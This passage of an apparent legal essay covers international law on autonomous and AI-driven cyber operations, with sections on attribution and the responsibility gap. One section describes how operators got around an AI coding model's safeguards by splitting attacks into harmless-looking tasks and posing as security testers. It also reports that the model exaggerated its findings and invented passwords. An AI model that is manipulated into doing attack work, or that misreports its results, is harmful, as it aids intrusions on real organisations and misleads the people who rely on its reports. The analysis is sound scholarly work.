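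Governments disagree about smaller effects. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence*, Haataja (2024) reports that statements by France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems violates their sovereignty, whereas New Zealand maintains that some intrusions do not. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. But Schmitt, Haataja and the Tallinn Manual's experts think that the rule, where it applies, does not require intent, so a program that a state sends only to map a foreign network breaches the rule if it unexpectedly damages the network.

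A state breaches the rule of non-intervention only if it intentionally coerces another state over a matter that the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. In Schmitt's example, a state attacks another country's only international port with ransomware. The attack is an intervention if the attacker wants to force the country to ship its goods through the attacker's network, but not if the attacker just wants money, even though the port suffers the same damage.

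In another of Schmitt's examples, a state steals vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. The state did not intend the delay, so on Schmitt's account there was no unlawful intervention.

Haataja concludes that a state that sets out to coerce another breaches the rule against intervention even if its software does so in ways nobody planned. According to the Tallinn Manual, the operation need not succeed. A minority of the manual's experts thought it was enough for an operation to have the effect of depriving a state of control over the matter. This wording seems to leave room for accidental intervention, but Haataja still treats the state's intent as necessary.

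The UN Charter's ban on the use of force also depends on effects. Most states compare the "scale and effects" of a cyber operation with those of a conventional attack, so a programming error that destroys a power station's turbines can be a use of force. According to Haataja, lawyers do not generally regard intent as an element of the ban, although the ICJ's remark in the Nicaragua case that armed force always involves some coercion might suggest that intent matters here too.

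The Stuxnet worm spread by accident to computers in other countries but did no damage outside Iran. Haataja imagines a version that also damaged equipment elsewhere. Its use would then break different rules of international law in different countries.

| Rule | Iran, the intended target | A country where the worm unexpectedly wrecks centrifuges | A country where the worm only copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
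| Sovereignty | Breach | Breach | Breach on the French and Iranian view, but not on New Zealand's |
| Non-intervention | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Use of force | Breach | Breach | No breach |

The finding of intervention in Iran is open to challenge. Haataja treats uranium enrichment as a matter for Iran to decide, but the UN Security Council had been demanding since 2006 that Iran suspend it. A valid claim of self-defence would justify the damage in Iran, but not in a country that had not attacked anyone.

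### Knowledge and care in attack

In the hypothetical case of the eleven databases, the two states are at war, so the dispute would mainly be about the rules on attack. Whether an attack breaches these rules depends less on its result than on what the attackers knew and how careful they were. Unexpected civilian harm does not breach the rule of proportionality unless a reasonable commander would have expected it. The rule of precautions requires reasonable care, so attackers can breach it by failing to check a target, even if the target turns out to be military.

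Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor writing in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, goes through the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to see whether autonomous weapons could comply. He argues that the article requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it, and that the standard should be the best application possible rather than the best humanly possible. Many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross disagree, but Jensen's account of the duties is useful whoever is right.

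Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including deliveries by unmanned vehicles. The Tallinn Manual's experts think that in cyber operations this requires awareness of the situation throughout the operation, not just during preparation. The unit in the invented case would find it hard to show that it had this awareness, since its software moved through the enemy's network for two days with nobody directing it. The duty to verify targets applies to all who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Jensen thinks these people can include those who built the tool, mapped the network and installed the software, as well as the officer who released it.

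Jensen also thinks that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack in response to information from outside or from its own sensors, but accepts that the duty to cancel lasts only until launch. The duty ended before any database was lost if releasing the software was the launch, but continued for two days if each deletion was a separate attack. The second reading protects civilians better and fits better with the experts' insistence on continuous awareness.

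Software that responds to an enemy within seconds leaves no time for precautions during the exchange. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) would therefore allow states to take some precautions beforehand and others afterwards. Before any incursion, a state would map its likely adversary's networks and use decoy files to study intruders. It would also have other systems monitor the program that responds. Afterwards, it would help repair unnecessary damage, including damage in third countries, and review the program's performance. In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book, Margulies suggests that reviewers change the program's inputs or design to find out what would have prevented a mistake.

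Margulies wants these precautions to apply to self-defence and to lesser responses in peacetime, as well as to attacks in war. He acknowledges that the duty to take them outside armed conflict is still emerging, but he thinks that taking them already counts as evidence of care. He would give states that take them some leeway if their response turned out to be disproportionate.

The precautions are sensible, but reconnaissance could involve entering foreign networks, which France and Iran appear to regard as a violation in itself. The leeway is also hard to justify to a third country, which would suffer some of the harm from a conflict it has no part in.

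### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the rule of distinction by attacking a civilian object that its forces sincerely believed to be military. According to Schmitt, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic holds that an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse the state under humanitarian law. The wording of the rules gives this view some support. They forbid making civilians the "object of attack", which suggests that the attackers' aim matters, and attackers can do everything "feasible" to verify a target, as the rules require, and still be mistaken.

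Lawyers who read the rules strictly can reply that the ban on attacking civilians contains no exception for mistakes. On that reading, an officer who took every care might escape prosecution, but the state would still owe reparation. Schmitt accepts that humanitarian law has its own doctrine of mistake, but his discussion of sovereignty provides the best argument for the strict reading. If a reasonable mistake prevents a breach, no reparation is due, and the victim bears the loss caused by the attacker's error. The ICJ's Oil Platforms judgment of 2003 seems to reject mistake as an excuse in self-defence. It does not settle the question for targeting, because the rules on when a state may use force are separate from those on what it may attack.

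Software makes the excuse harder to apply because the people involved may have had no belief about the object that was hit. In the invented case, the officer and the engineers had never heard of the medicine supplier. They believed only that their description would pick out the enemy army's databases. If reasonable mistakes excuse the state, its responsibility depends on whether that belief was reasonable, and it probably was not if nobody had asked who else bought the product. On the strict reading, the state would be responsible for the eleventh database however thoroughly its engineers had tested the software.

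A known error rate makes it harder to excuse civilian losses as honest mistakes. Suppose tests show that two in every hundred databases that match the description are civilian, and planners expect the software to wipe 500. They then expect about ten civilian losses, even though they don't know which databases those will be. Lawyers should treat these losses as expected harm, and ask whether the harm was excessive and whether a narrower description would have avoided it.

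Anyone applying the lenient reading must also decide whose knowledge counts. If the unnamed officials' account of the Minab strike is correct, the officers who approved it may have made an honest mistake, even though the analyst's note that would have corrected it was in another of the military's systems. If only the officers' knowledge counted, a force could make its errors more excusable by keeping its databases separate. Any test of reasonableness should therefore also consider how the force stores and shares information.

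### Automated counter-attack

Mistakes of fact are a particular danger when a program decides whether to hit back. Haataja imagines a program called Chaos that defends state A's government networks. When blocking hostile traffic from state B is not enough, Chaos traces the source and can disable the computers there. Few states would object to the tracing, but disabling the computers would probably violate state B's sovereignty, so state A would need a legal justification.

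Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* considers three possible justifications, as well as responses that need no justification because they are already lawful.

| Reply | What must be true first | Must a state be behind the hostile operation? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack, usually understood as the gravest form of force, is under way or, on a disputed view, imminent | Disputed | Only the force needed to end the attack, and only if peaceful means would fail |
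| Countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make a state stop or repair its own breach | Another state has breached an obligation | Yes | No use of force. It must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible |
| Plea of necessity | An essential interest faces grave and imminent danger, and there is no other way to protect it | No | No serious harm to another state's essential interests |
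| Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act | Nothing | No | It must stay lawful |

Chaos would have to recognise an armed attack before replying in self-defence. Whether an operation counts as an armed attack depends on deaths and damage outside the network as well as on what happens inside it. The United States claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force, while most states require a graver attack. Before taking a countermeasure, Chaos would have to determine whether state B had broken a rule, and for some rules that depends on state B's purpose.

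Chaos would also have to establish that state B was responsible, because a countermeasure against the wrong state is itself a breach of international law. Chaos might identify the computer that sent the hostile traffic, but private criminals could be using it, or a third state could have hijacked it.

Another of Haataja's examples concerns the reply to a cyber operation. Chaos detects state B's malware in the power grid at a time of high tension. Force is unnecessary if Chaos can simply delete the malware. If it can't, state A still has to consider whether diplomacy might work, and a program monitoring network traffic may have no data on a telephone call between the two foreign ministers. Chaos would also need to predict what else depends on the computers it disables, since the effects of a proportionate reply to state B could spread to a hospital in state C.

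Stroppa argues that programmers cannot encode such judgements because they are qualitative. This argument was more convincing when defensive software mostly followed fixed rules. Language models now routinely make qualitative judgements, so the stronger objections are that the program lacks information from outside the network and the authority to make political decisions. France, for example, considers a plea of necessity a political decision that a government must make case by case.

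The speed of an automatic reply creates a further difficulty, because the Articles on State Responsibility require a state to call on the wrongdoer to stop before it takes countermeasures. They also require notice of the countermeasures, except for urgent ones. Stroppa thinks that even an urgent reply must follow a call to stop, which would rule out an instant one. Schmitt reports that several governments reject any duty to give notice when notice would make the measure less likely to succeed. He thinks an automatic reply could be lawful if the state can give a convincing reason for acting without warning.

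If Chaos gets the facts wrong, state A bears most of the risk. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state takes countermeasures "at its peril", and most of the Tallinn Manual's experts agreed. In self-defence, however, they would excuse a reasonable mistake of fact, because failing to answer an armed attack can have serious consequences. That exception would not help a state whose programmers had set the legal threshold too low, since that is a mistake of law.

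Stroppa concludes that, for now, states should automate only retorsion. Slowing down hostile traffic on the defender's own network is one example. Stroppa also suggests that a program could gain access to the attacker's network but not use that access until officials decide what to do. This is riskier, because gaining access may already breach international law under the standard that France and Iran seem to apply.

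### Reviewing software that changes after approval

A force can catch some of these problems before it uses the software. When one of the 174 parties to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. States outside the Protocol arguably have a more general duty to check, according to Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland's chapter on reviews in Liivoja and Väljataga's book. The Protocol does not define "weapon" or prescribe a review procedure, so governments have considerable freedom to decide whether a piece of software needs a review.

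Reviewers approve a weapon based on evidence of how it behaves. If its behaviour later changes, that evidence may no longer apply. Jensen therefore includes in the process any necessary follow-up reviews of weapons that change, adapt or "learn" in use.

Correcting a spelling mistake in a software menu does not require a legal review. But a new target description, a new way of spreading or an updated AI model could invalidate earlier test results, even if a supplier made the change without telling the force. Software that learns during an operation may change faster than any office can review it. A force could stop the learning before release. It could also have reviewers approve limits that the learning cannot alter, and require a new review before anyone widens them.

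Jensen believes that, with rigorous reviews, the rules on precautions would not prevent the use of autonomous weapons. His view relies heavily on a review process that, as he admits, states do not always follow strictly. Reviewers also assess a weapon before anyone knows the details of a particular attack. They might have approved the database-wiping software on the mistaken assumption that planners would check who else used the product.

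### Foreseeable harm and lost control

In March 2026 Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, proposed judging AI cyber operations by objective standards: their effects, what caused them and whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Marques argues that machine-learning systems are too opaque for lawyers to reconstruct intent. A state that released such a system without proper tests or supervision would be responsible for the foreseeable harm that followed. The state could not normally avoid responsibility by blaming an enemy for corrupting the system's training data, because that technique is well known. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference might break the chain of causation.

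This would prevent a government from escaping responsibility just by saying that its software surprised it. But making foreseeability a condition of responsibility could weaken the existing law on sovereignty and the use of force. Schmitt concludes that a state can breach a rule that has no intent requirement even if the consequences were unforeseeable. Under Marques's test, a government could defend itself by showing that no reasonable person would have predicted the damage. This might be easier with less predictable software, unless courts treated releasing such software as a foreseeable risk in itself.

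The proposal is also a poor fit for non-intervention. That rule depends on the government's purpose in releasing a program, which the program's opacity does not conceal. Foreseeability is more useful in war, where the rules on proportionality and precautions already depend on what attackers should have expected. Even there, the answer depends on how precisely lawyers describe the harm. Almost anyone could foresee that a self-copying program might reach some civilian computer, but few could have predicted that it would reach the medicine supplier.

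Haataja gives foreseeability a smaller role, as a guide for designers. States should consider foreseeable unintended effects as well as intended ones, test their software rigorously, and limit where it can spread and how long it can run. These measures reduce the risk of a breach, but on Haataja's account they would not excuse a state whose software still did serious damage abroad.

Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a guide for operators and governments, lists loss of control as one of seven "red flags" for operations below the level of armed conflict. The think tank developed the flags with the help of 34 interviews, a survey and a workshop. Loss of control covers worms without reliable kill switches, AI-written code that nobody has properly reviewed and access points left open for criminals to find. It also covers agencies without oversight and contractors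 whom a state leaves to act on their own initiative. Interface wants affected states to respond firmly once they are confident enough about who was behind the operation.

Because this is a political standard rather than a legal test, an affected state could object to a badly controlled worm before it did any damage, without first settling what counts as a violation of sovereignty. It could also criticise a government for failing to supervise a contractor, even if the contractor's conduct was not legally attributable to that government. But outsiders often can't tell whether a program has a kill switch until someone uses the switch or the program escapes. Wide spread, like Stuxnet's, also does not prove that a program's makers lost control of the damage.

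Not every response to a red flag is lawful. Interface suggests that a state may be allowed to disable systems containing a badly controlled worm before the operation takes full effect. If those systems were abroad, the state would usually need a legal justification. It could not take countermeasures if the use of the worm had not yet broken any rule, and a plea of necessity would require a grave and imminent danger, not just evidence of careless design.

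## Proving which state ran an automated cyber operation

In the hypothetical case of the eleven databases, the victims would have had little doubt about who released the software, because their country was at war. In peacetime, an injured state may start with only damaged computers and a list of governments with a possible motive. Lawyers can apply the rules on state organs and proxies only after investigators establish who did what, and automation makes parts of the investigation harder.

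### From an intrusion to an accusation

Suppose malware disables the cranes at a container port. Technicians copy the malware and the server records, which show how the intruders got in, which outside machines the malware contacted and whether its code resembles anything from earlier attacks. Intelligence agencies add other evidence, such as intercepted messages, informants' reports or material they have collected from inside foreign networks. Together they may trace the operation to a particular group or military unit.

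Government lawyers then ask whether the unit is a state organ, or whether a private group was acting for a state, and which obligation the operation breached. Ministers decide whether to say anything in public. Britain treats that decision as a matter of policy, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national positions. Canada holds that states need not reveal the basis for an accusation, according to its position published by NATO CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Chen and colleagues found no government whose published position treats disclosure as a legal duty, although Russia has argued that nobody should publicly blame a state without giving technical evidence.

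### How much proof is enough

In court, the state that makes an accusation normally has to prove it. Some writers want to reverse this for cyber operations and make the state whose servers launched the attack prove its innocence, because it has better access to the facts. Chen and colleagues find no such rule in existing law. They describe four standards of proof, from the lowest to the highest:

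- Prima facie evidence supports a claim unless the other side rebuts it.
- A preponderance of evidence outweighs the evidence on the other side.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no room for rational doubt.

*Error 404* (Shrivastava, 2022) shows how the International Court of Justice's standard of proof varies with the case. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain could not collect direct evidence in waters that Albania controlled, so the Court let it rely on circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the mines. But that evidence had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charges were exceptionally grave. The victim of a cyber operation is in a similar position to Britain's, since the attackers' computers, orders and staff are usually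 abroad. The Court would probably accept circumstantial evidence from the victim but might require that evidence to meet a high standard.

Governments have not agreed on a standard of proof for decisions they make outside court. Shrivastava reports the American view that the law of state responsibility sets no burden or standard of proof for a state deciding how to respond. Estonia, in a statement that NATO CCDCOE reproduces, asks that a state's conclusion be reasonable, not absolutely certain, and would consider political context and patterns of behaviour as well as technical information. Brazil argues that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard. The European members of Chen and colleagues' group think international law prescribes no particular standard outside court, while the Chinese members think there is some minimum, though perhaps not one that can be clearly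 defined.

Under the prevailing view, according to Chen and colleagues, a state needs more evidence for a more severe response. The rule that excuses reasonable mistakes in self-defence but not in countermeasures has nearly the opposite effect, since only self-defence allows military force. In *Who Did It?*, Davis equates the rule on countermeasures with requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, and would instead make the standard stricter with the severity of the response.

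A rule that excuses no mistakes is not, strictly speaking, a standard of proof, because a state that takes a countermeasure against the wrong government breaks the law even if its evidence was excellent. If a state guesses correctly on thin evidence, its countermeasure may well be lawful.

Investigators may also break the law while collecting evidence, for example by secretly copying files from a server abroad. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court condemned the way Britain had gathered some of its evidence but used it anyway. The Chinese members of Chen's group would not let a state base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained material. The European members think that the accusation can stand if it is correct, but that the accusing state must answer separately for how it got the evidence.

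### Why no court has settled the standard

International courts have not had a chance to choose a standard for cyber operations, because states have not sued one another over them. Just Security's *Will Victims of Cyber Attacks Soon Get Their Day in Court?* gives several reasons. Many states are reluctant to let an outside court judge their disputes, especially when the evidence comes from secret sources. Litigation is slow and expensive. States with large cyber forces also prefer to call an attack "malicious" or "irresponsible" rather than "unlawful", because a rule that made the attack unlawful would also restrict their own operations.

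A state that wants to sue needs a court with jurisdiction. More than 300 treaties allow a party to take disputes about the treaty to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. If a hacker with one state's approval caused an airliner to crash in another, the victim state could demand that the hacker's state extradite or prosecute the hacker under the Montreal Convention on civil aviation, and could eventually sue if it refused. But that case would concern the duty to extradite or prosecute, and the Court might never have to decide whether the crash was an act of the state.

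The European Court of Human Rights has done the most to help claimants who cannot get the evidence. In recent cases against Russia, including one brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, Russia held most of the information and would not investigate properly. The Court put the burden on Russia to show that no violation had occurred, and drew adverse inferences from its failure to cooperate. A similar approach would help the victims of an autonomous program whose logs the attacking state refuses to release. But Russia left the European Convention in 2022, and the Court cannot hear complaints about what it has done since.

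### Three levels of attribution

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, divide attribution into three levels, which they call the Tripartite Attribution Framework:

- **Technical attribution** asks which state's system acted. It requires several independent forensic clues that point to the same state, none of which would be enough alone.
- **Operational attribution** asks who deployed the system. It requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated it.
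- **Command attribution** asks who was in command. It is met if the commander who authorised the operation knew, or should have known, what kinds of things the system would do, and did not take reasonable steps to stop anyone using it unlawfully.

They add a fourth level, review by a legislature, which is not a legal test.

Investigators need separate evidence of who wrote the malware, who released it and what commanders approved. Suppose technicians match the malware in the port to tools that a foreign cyber command wrote. A criminal may have stolen those tools, so the match does not prove that the command released the malware. A leaked order may then show that one of the command's units released it, but the general who signed the order may have approved only a search of the port's network. Even a genuine order may not show what the general understood. Malik and colleagues quote the Tallinn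 Manual's warning that tracing an operation to government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" against that government.

The three levels are more useful for sorting evidence than as law. Malik and colleagues describe them all as legally binding, but technical attribution is only evidence that a lawyer may use in an argument. Their operational level also requires more than the law does. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if nobody can name the unit or produce its orders, so reliable evidence that some part of a country's army released a worm would be enough. The command level mainly concerns whether an individual committed a crime, and a state can be responsible even if no commander committed one.

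Malik and colleagues apply the levels to three operations. The table adds one they did not assess, the campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

| Operation | What people decided | What the software decided | Labels for system, deployer and commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Which equipment to sabotage, how to do it and how to get the worm into the plant | Whether it had found that equipment, and when to act | Strong, unsatisfied, unsatisfied |
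| NotPetya (2017) | To release it through Ukrainian tax software and let it spread | Which machines to infect next, inside and outside Ukraine | Resolved, undocumented, undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Probably almost everything | Nothing of importance that anyone has shown | Weak, undocumented, unresolvable |
| The campaign reported in November 2025 | Targets, when to start breaking in, how to use stolen passwords and what data to take | How to search networks, which flaws to try and which stolen data looked valuable | None |

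### Stuxnet

Stuxnet needed human help to get into the Iranian plant's computers, but Liivoja and Väljataga note that it needed no real-time instructions after that. Malik and colleagues call it a "human-supervised deployment", which is true of the preparations at most.

The worm could not receive commands inside the plant, so investigators there had none to trace. But anyone who obtained a copy could work out its purpose from the code, which specified what equipment to look for and what to do to it. An AI agent that receives its goal in ordinary language may leave much less evidence on the victim's machine.

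Malik and colleagues rate the technical attribution of the worm to the United States and Israel as strong, citing its exploits, its use of previously unknown flaws and its digital certificates. These features show that a skilled and well-funded team built the worm, but they do not identify a country. Malik and colleagues identify the two states from journalists' reconstructions and the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which may be good evidence but are not forensic.

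No authorisation record has become public, so the two "unsatisfied" labels are correct as defined. A court could hold either state responsible without such a record if it were convinced that people working for that state had released the worm. However, unnamed officials' accounts in books and newspapers might not meet a high standard of proof.

### NotPetya

NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through tax software in June 2017 and spread around the world by itself. Its operators chose where to release it but did not select each later victim. Because it destroyed data on the systems it infected, the victims had a lot of code to examine.

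On 15 February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the operation. DW quotes the British minister Tariq Ahmad as saying that the Russian government, "specifically the Russian military", was responsible. The White House called the operation "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences", according to The Japan Times (2018). Its statement did not name a rule of international law that Russia had broken. Such political accusations are common and give a court little to decide.

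On 15 October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020). The charges covered NotPetya and other operations. CyberScoop reports damage of more than $1 billion to American organisations and estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. Malik and colleagues note that states also imposed sanctions, but no state has taken Russia to an international court over NotPetya.

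Malik and colleagues treat the technical attribution as resolved on the basis of three clues in the indictment: the use of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool; the reuse of code from an earlier data-wiping program; and an overlap with servers from a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. The code and the servers are stronger evidence of who was responsible than Mimikatz, which is freely available and used by many hackers. The case number that Malik and colleagues give for the indictment has the form of a 2018 case, and their companion paper gives a different one, so it would be wise to check their references to particular paragraphs.

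The paper's label for who deployed NotPetya is "undocumented". This is correct by the paper's definition, because no Russian record authorising the operation is public and an indictment is not a substitute for one. But the label understates the public evidence, since the US indictment names a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and six of its officers. If the charges are true, Russia is responsible even without a record of authorisation, because the GRU is a state organ.

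An indictment is only an accusation, and an American court may never test the evidence because Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian nationals. The indictment also cannot show that a superior approved the worm's spread beyond Ukraine, so it is fair to call any such approval "undocumented".

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies have linked to China, kept access to American infrastructure networks for years. It mostly used tools already on its victims' systems, a technique known as "living off the land". This technique leaves few distinctive traces, so Malik and colleagues rate the technical attribution as weak. They consider command attribution impossible for now because no public record shows who in China's security services or armed forces gives orders for such operations.

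They also call the operation's movement through American networks "AI-driven" and treat it as their most AI-intensive case. They cite a US government advisory but quote nothing from it that mentions AI. Their companion paper, by Nayak and colleagues, says that by February 2024 the intruders had been in some networks for at least five years, so those intrusions began by early 2019, long before language models could break into a network. Some simpler form of automation may have helped, but living off the land does not require any, because people can type commands into ordinary administrative tools.

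The mistake matters because Nayak and colleagues exclude the SolarWinds intrusion from their sample, saying that human operators, not software, chose its actions. Without evidence that software chose Volt Typhoon's actions, they should have excluded that operation too. Volt Typhoon is better evidence about long-term secret access than about autonomy.

Volt Typhoon's legal status is also uncertain. Interface describes it as more aggressive than political espionage but below the threshold of armed conflict. Even if it were completely attributed to China, lawyers would still argue about whether keeping access to a power company's network without disrupting it breaks any legal rule.

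### The campaign reported in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of how people and an AI model divided the work of an espionage operation. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The operators had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a few.

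The operators ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inside a larger automated system that divided each attack into small technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

People chose the targets and made decisions at a few points. They approved the move from searching a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further, and decided which data to take and keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network after the break-in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and a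 person spent five to twenty minutes approving the final selection of data.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure therefore measures how much of the work Claude did, not who controlled the operation. The people decided whom to attack and what to steal. They also had to check Claude's results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented things, such as passwords that did not work.

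Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. This is good evidence that nobody was typing each command, but weaker evidence for an exact percentage, because Anthropic could not see any planning, research or manual hacking that the operators did outside its service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's data on misuse covers only its own models, and that more skilled attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. The campaign may therefore not be typical of the best state operations.

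There is much less evidence of China's involvement than of automation. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but the full report doesn't explain why. It doesn't identify a unit or say whether the operators were officials or contractors. It also includes no internet addresses or other technical traces that outsiders could compare with their own records. A later Anthropic report attributed the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. The change in wording may mean nothing, but no state could base a legal claim on either version alone.

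The technical level of the framework is awkward to apply here because it requires identifying which state's "system" acted. Claude belonged to an American company, but the system that gave it tasks belonged to the operators, who controlled the attacks. Even if that system was Chinese, an investigator would need to know whether its operators were state organs or acted for the state under the rules on proxies. The term "state-sponsored" could describe either, or a group that only received money from the state.

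### What automation removes and what it leaves

Investigators have often looked at when hackers work. If commands stop every evening in one time zone and on one country's public holidays, that suggests where the operators live. Agents that run all night weaken this clue. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group whose software kept collecting documents and looking for vulnerabilities while its operators were away. Thirteen of the group's agents collected documents on a schedule, including material from public American military websites.

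Human decisions can still leave a pattern. In the 2025 campaign, each attack had to wait for someone to approve the break-in. An investigator who had the times of those approvals could use them to see when people were working and ignore the hours when Claude was working alone. This clue would also disappear if the operators let the software approve its own attacks.

Shared tools create a more serious difficulty. The 2025 operators mostly used publicly available hacking tools, and anyone can now download software that coordinates AI agents in much the same way. A complicated attack used to suggest a state with many trained staff, but may now be the work of one person. Anthropic says an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the ability to coordinate AI tools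 now separated high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill did.

Shared tools can greatly weaken the case against a state. Suppose an investigator initially puts the odds that state A attacked the port at 1 to 10. The malware has three features, each five times as likely to appear if state A was responsible as if someone else was. If the features are independent, the investigator multiplies the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which raises them to 125 to 10, a probability of about 93 per cent. But if all three features come from a single software package that state A often uses, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 5 to 10, or 33 per cent. If every hacker uses the package, the features are not evidence against state A, and the probability stays at about 9 per cent.

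Real investigators seldom have such exact numbers, but they face the same problem, so Malik and colleagues are right to insist on independent clues.

Attackers can also automate the removal of clues. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation whose software agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. Investigators who link attacks by comparing code would then have less to compare. Anthropic still found a Russian-speaking operator who used the handle "JackPoterz", and it considered the group's methods and targets consistent with earlier public reports about the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operation frequently targeted Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Targets can remain useful evidence after code has been rewritten, because a government's intelligence needs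 are harder to change.

Identifying the operators may not establish the state's role. Anthropic traced the Chinese-speaking group to Changsha and identified two of its members as university students. The group collected material of interest to Chinese intelligence and explored foreign government networks, but focused its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. The students might have been working for an intelligence service, hoping to impress one or building up skills for a job. Their names and interest in military documents are not enough to determine which. An injured state would still need evidence that they held public authority or acted on China's instructions or under its direction or control.

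### Logs in the hands of AI companies

Automation also creates evidence that investigators of Stuxnet did not have. When operators use a commercial model, its provider may have records of their instructions, the model's replies and when a person approved each step. In the 2025 campaign, Claude also wrote detailed notes on the attacks so that work could resume after a break or pass to another operator. Such records can show what the operators wanted and what they left to the software. They could help with attribution at the operational and command levels, where public evidence is usually weakest.

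Account records do not show who actually used an account, because attackers may register under false names or use someone else's account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys to AI services. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so an investigator who relied on the account records alone would have suspected the wrong people. A state could hide its role in the same way by using keys stolen from a company in another country.

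The logs also record what a model reported, which may differ from what happened. Claude might have written that it had entered a ministry's database with a stolen password when the password had not worked, so investigators would have to compare the log with the ministry's own records. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. Chen and colleagues accept that AI can help process large amounts of evidence but warn that others must be able to understand and verify its results. A court would probably want experts to check important findings against the original logs.

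Limited access to evidence is another obstacle. Anthropic decided what to publish about the campaign, and it shared information with the authorities and affected organisations. Governments on good terms with the United States may get more information than others. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the campaign is understood, since it argues in its report that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. This interest is no reason to think the report is false, but a court should be cautious about relying on a summary by a company that holds the only copy of the logs.

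An armed force that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no logs with any company. The records of instructions and approvals then stay with the state that has the most reason to hide them. The injured state would have to obtain them through spying or a leak, or persuade a court to treat the other state's refusal to produce them as evidence against that state.

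## Commanders, operators and legislatures

Suppose an injured state obtains the logs and proves that a foreign army's software killed its civilians. If the attack broke international law, the foreign state is responsible, because an army's conduct is the state's own. But to convict someone, a criminal court must find that a particular person performed the forbidden act with the state of mind the crime requires, and there may be no such person.

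### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. As Gaeta summarises the argument, a machine that learns from its surroundings will inevitably make mistakes while in use, and neither its makers nor its users can foresee them. Matthias thought that society must either accept some harm for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines and their benefits.

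In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied a similar argument to weapons. He thought that people can fight a war justly only if they can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. A programmer who warned users about a weapon's limits seems blameless, a commander cannot determine what a truly autonomous weapon chooses, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer achieves nothing. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

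As with state responsibility, Gaeta replies that whoever uses the weapon performs the attack, even if software finds, selects and strikes the target. A malfunction doesn't change this. Gaeta rejects the theory that any movement of a robot's arm is the robot's own act. Most criminal lawyers connect acts with human will, and in practice courts attribute the act to the user. An American court convicted a Tesla driver whose car ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. But the driver had a duty to supervise the car, so the case is less relevant to a weapon that nobody supervises.

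One International Criminal Court (ICC) judgment creates a difficulty for Gaeta. Abhimanyu George Jain, writing in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, points out that the judges defined directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". A defence lawyer could argue that the user decided on the attack but did not select the target. Gaeta's reading is more sensible, since a soldier should not be able to avoid directing an attack, in the legal sense, by automating part of it. But it does not answer Matthias's main point, because someone can launch an attack without foreseeing whom it will hit.

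### What a prosecutor must prove

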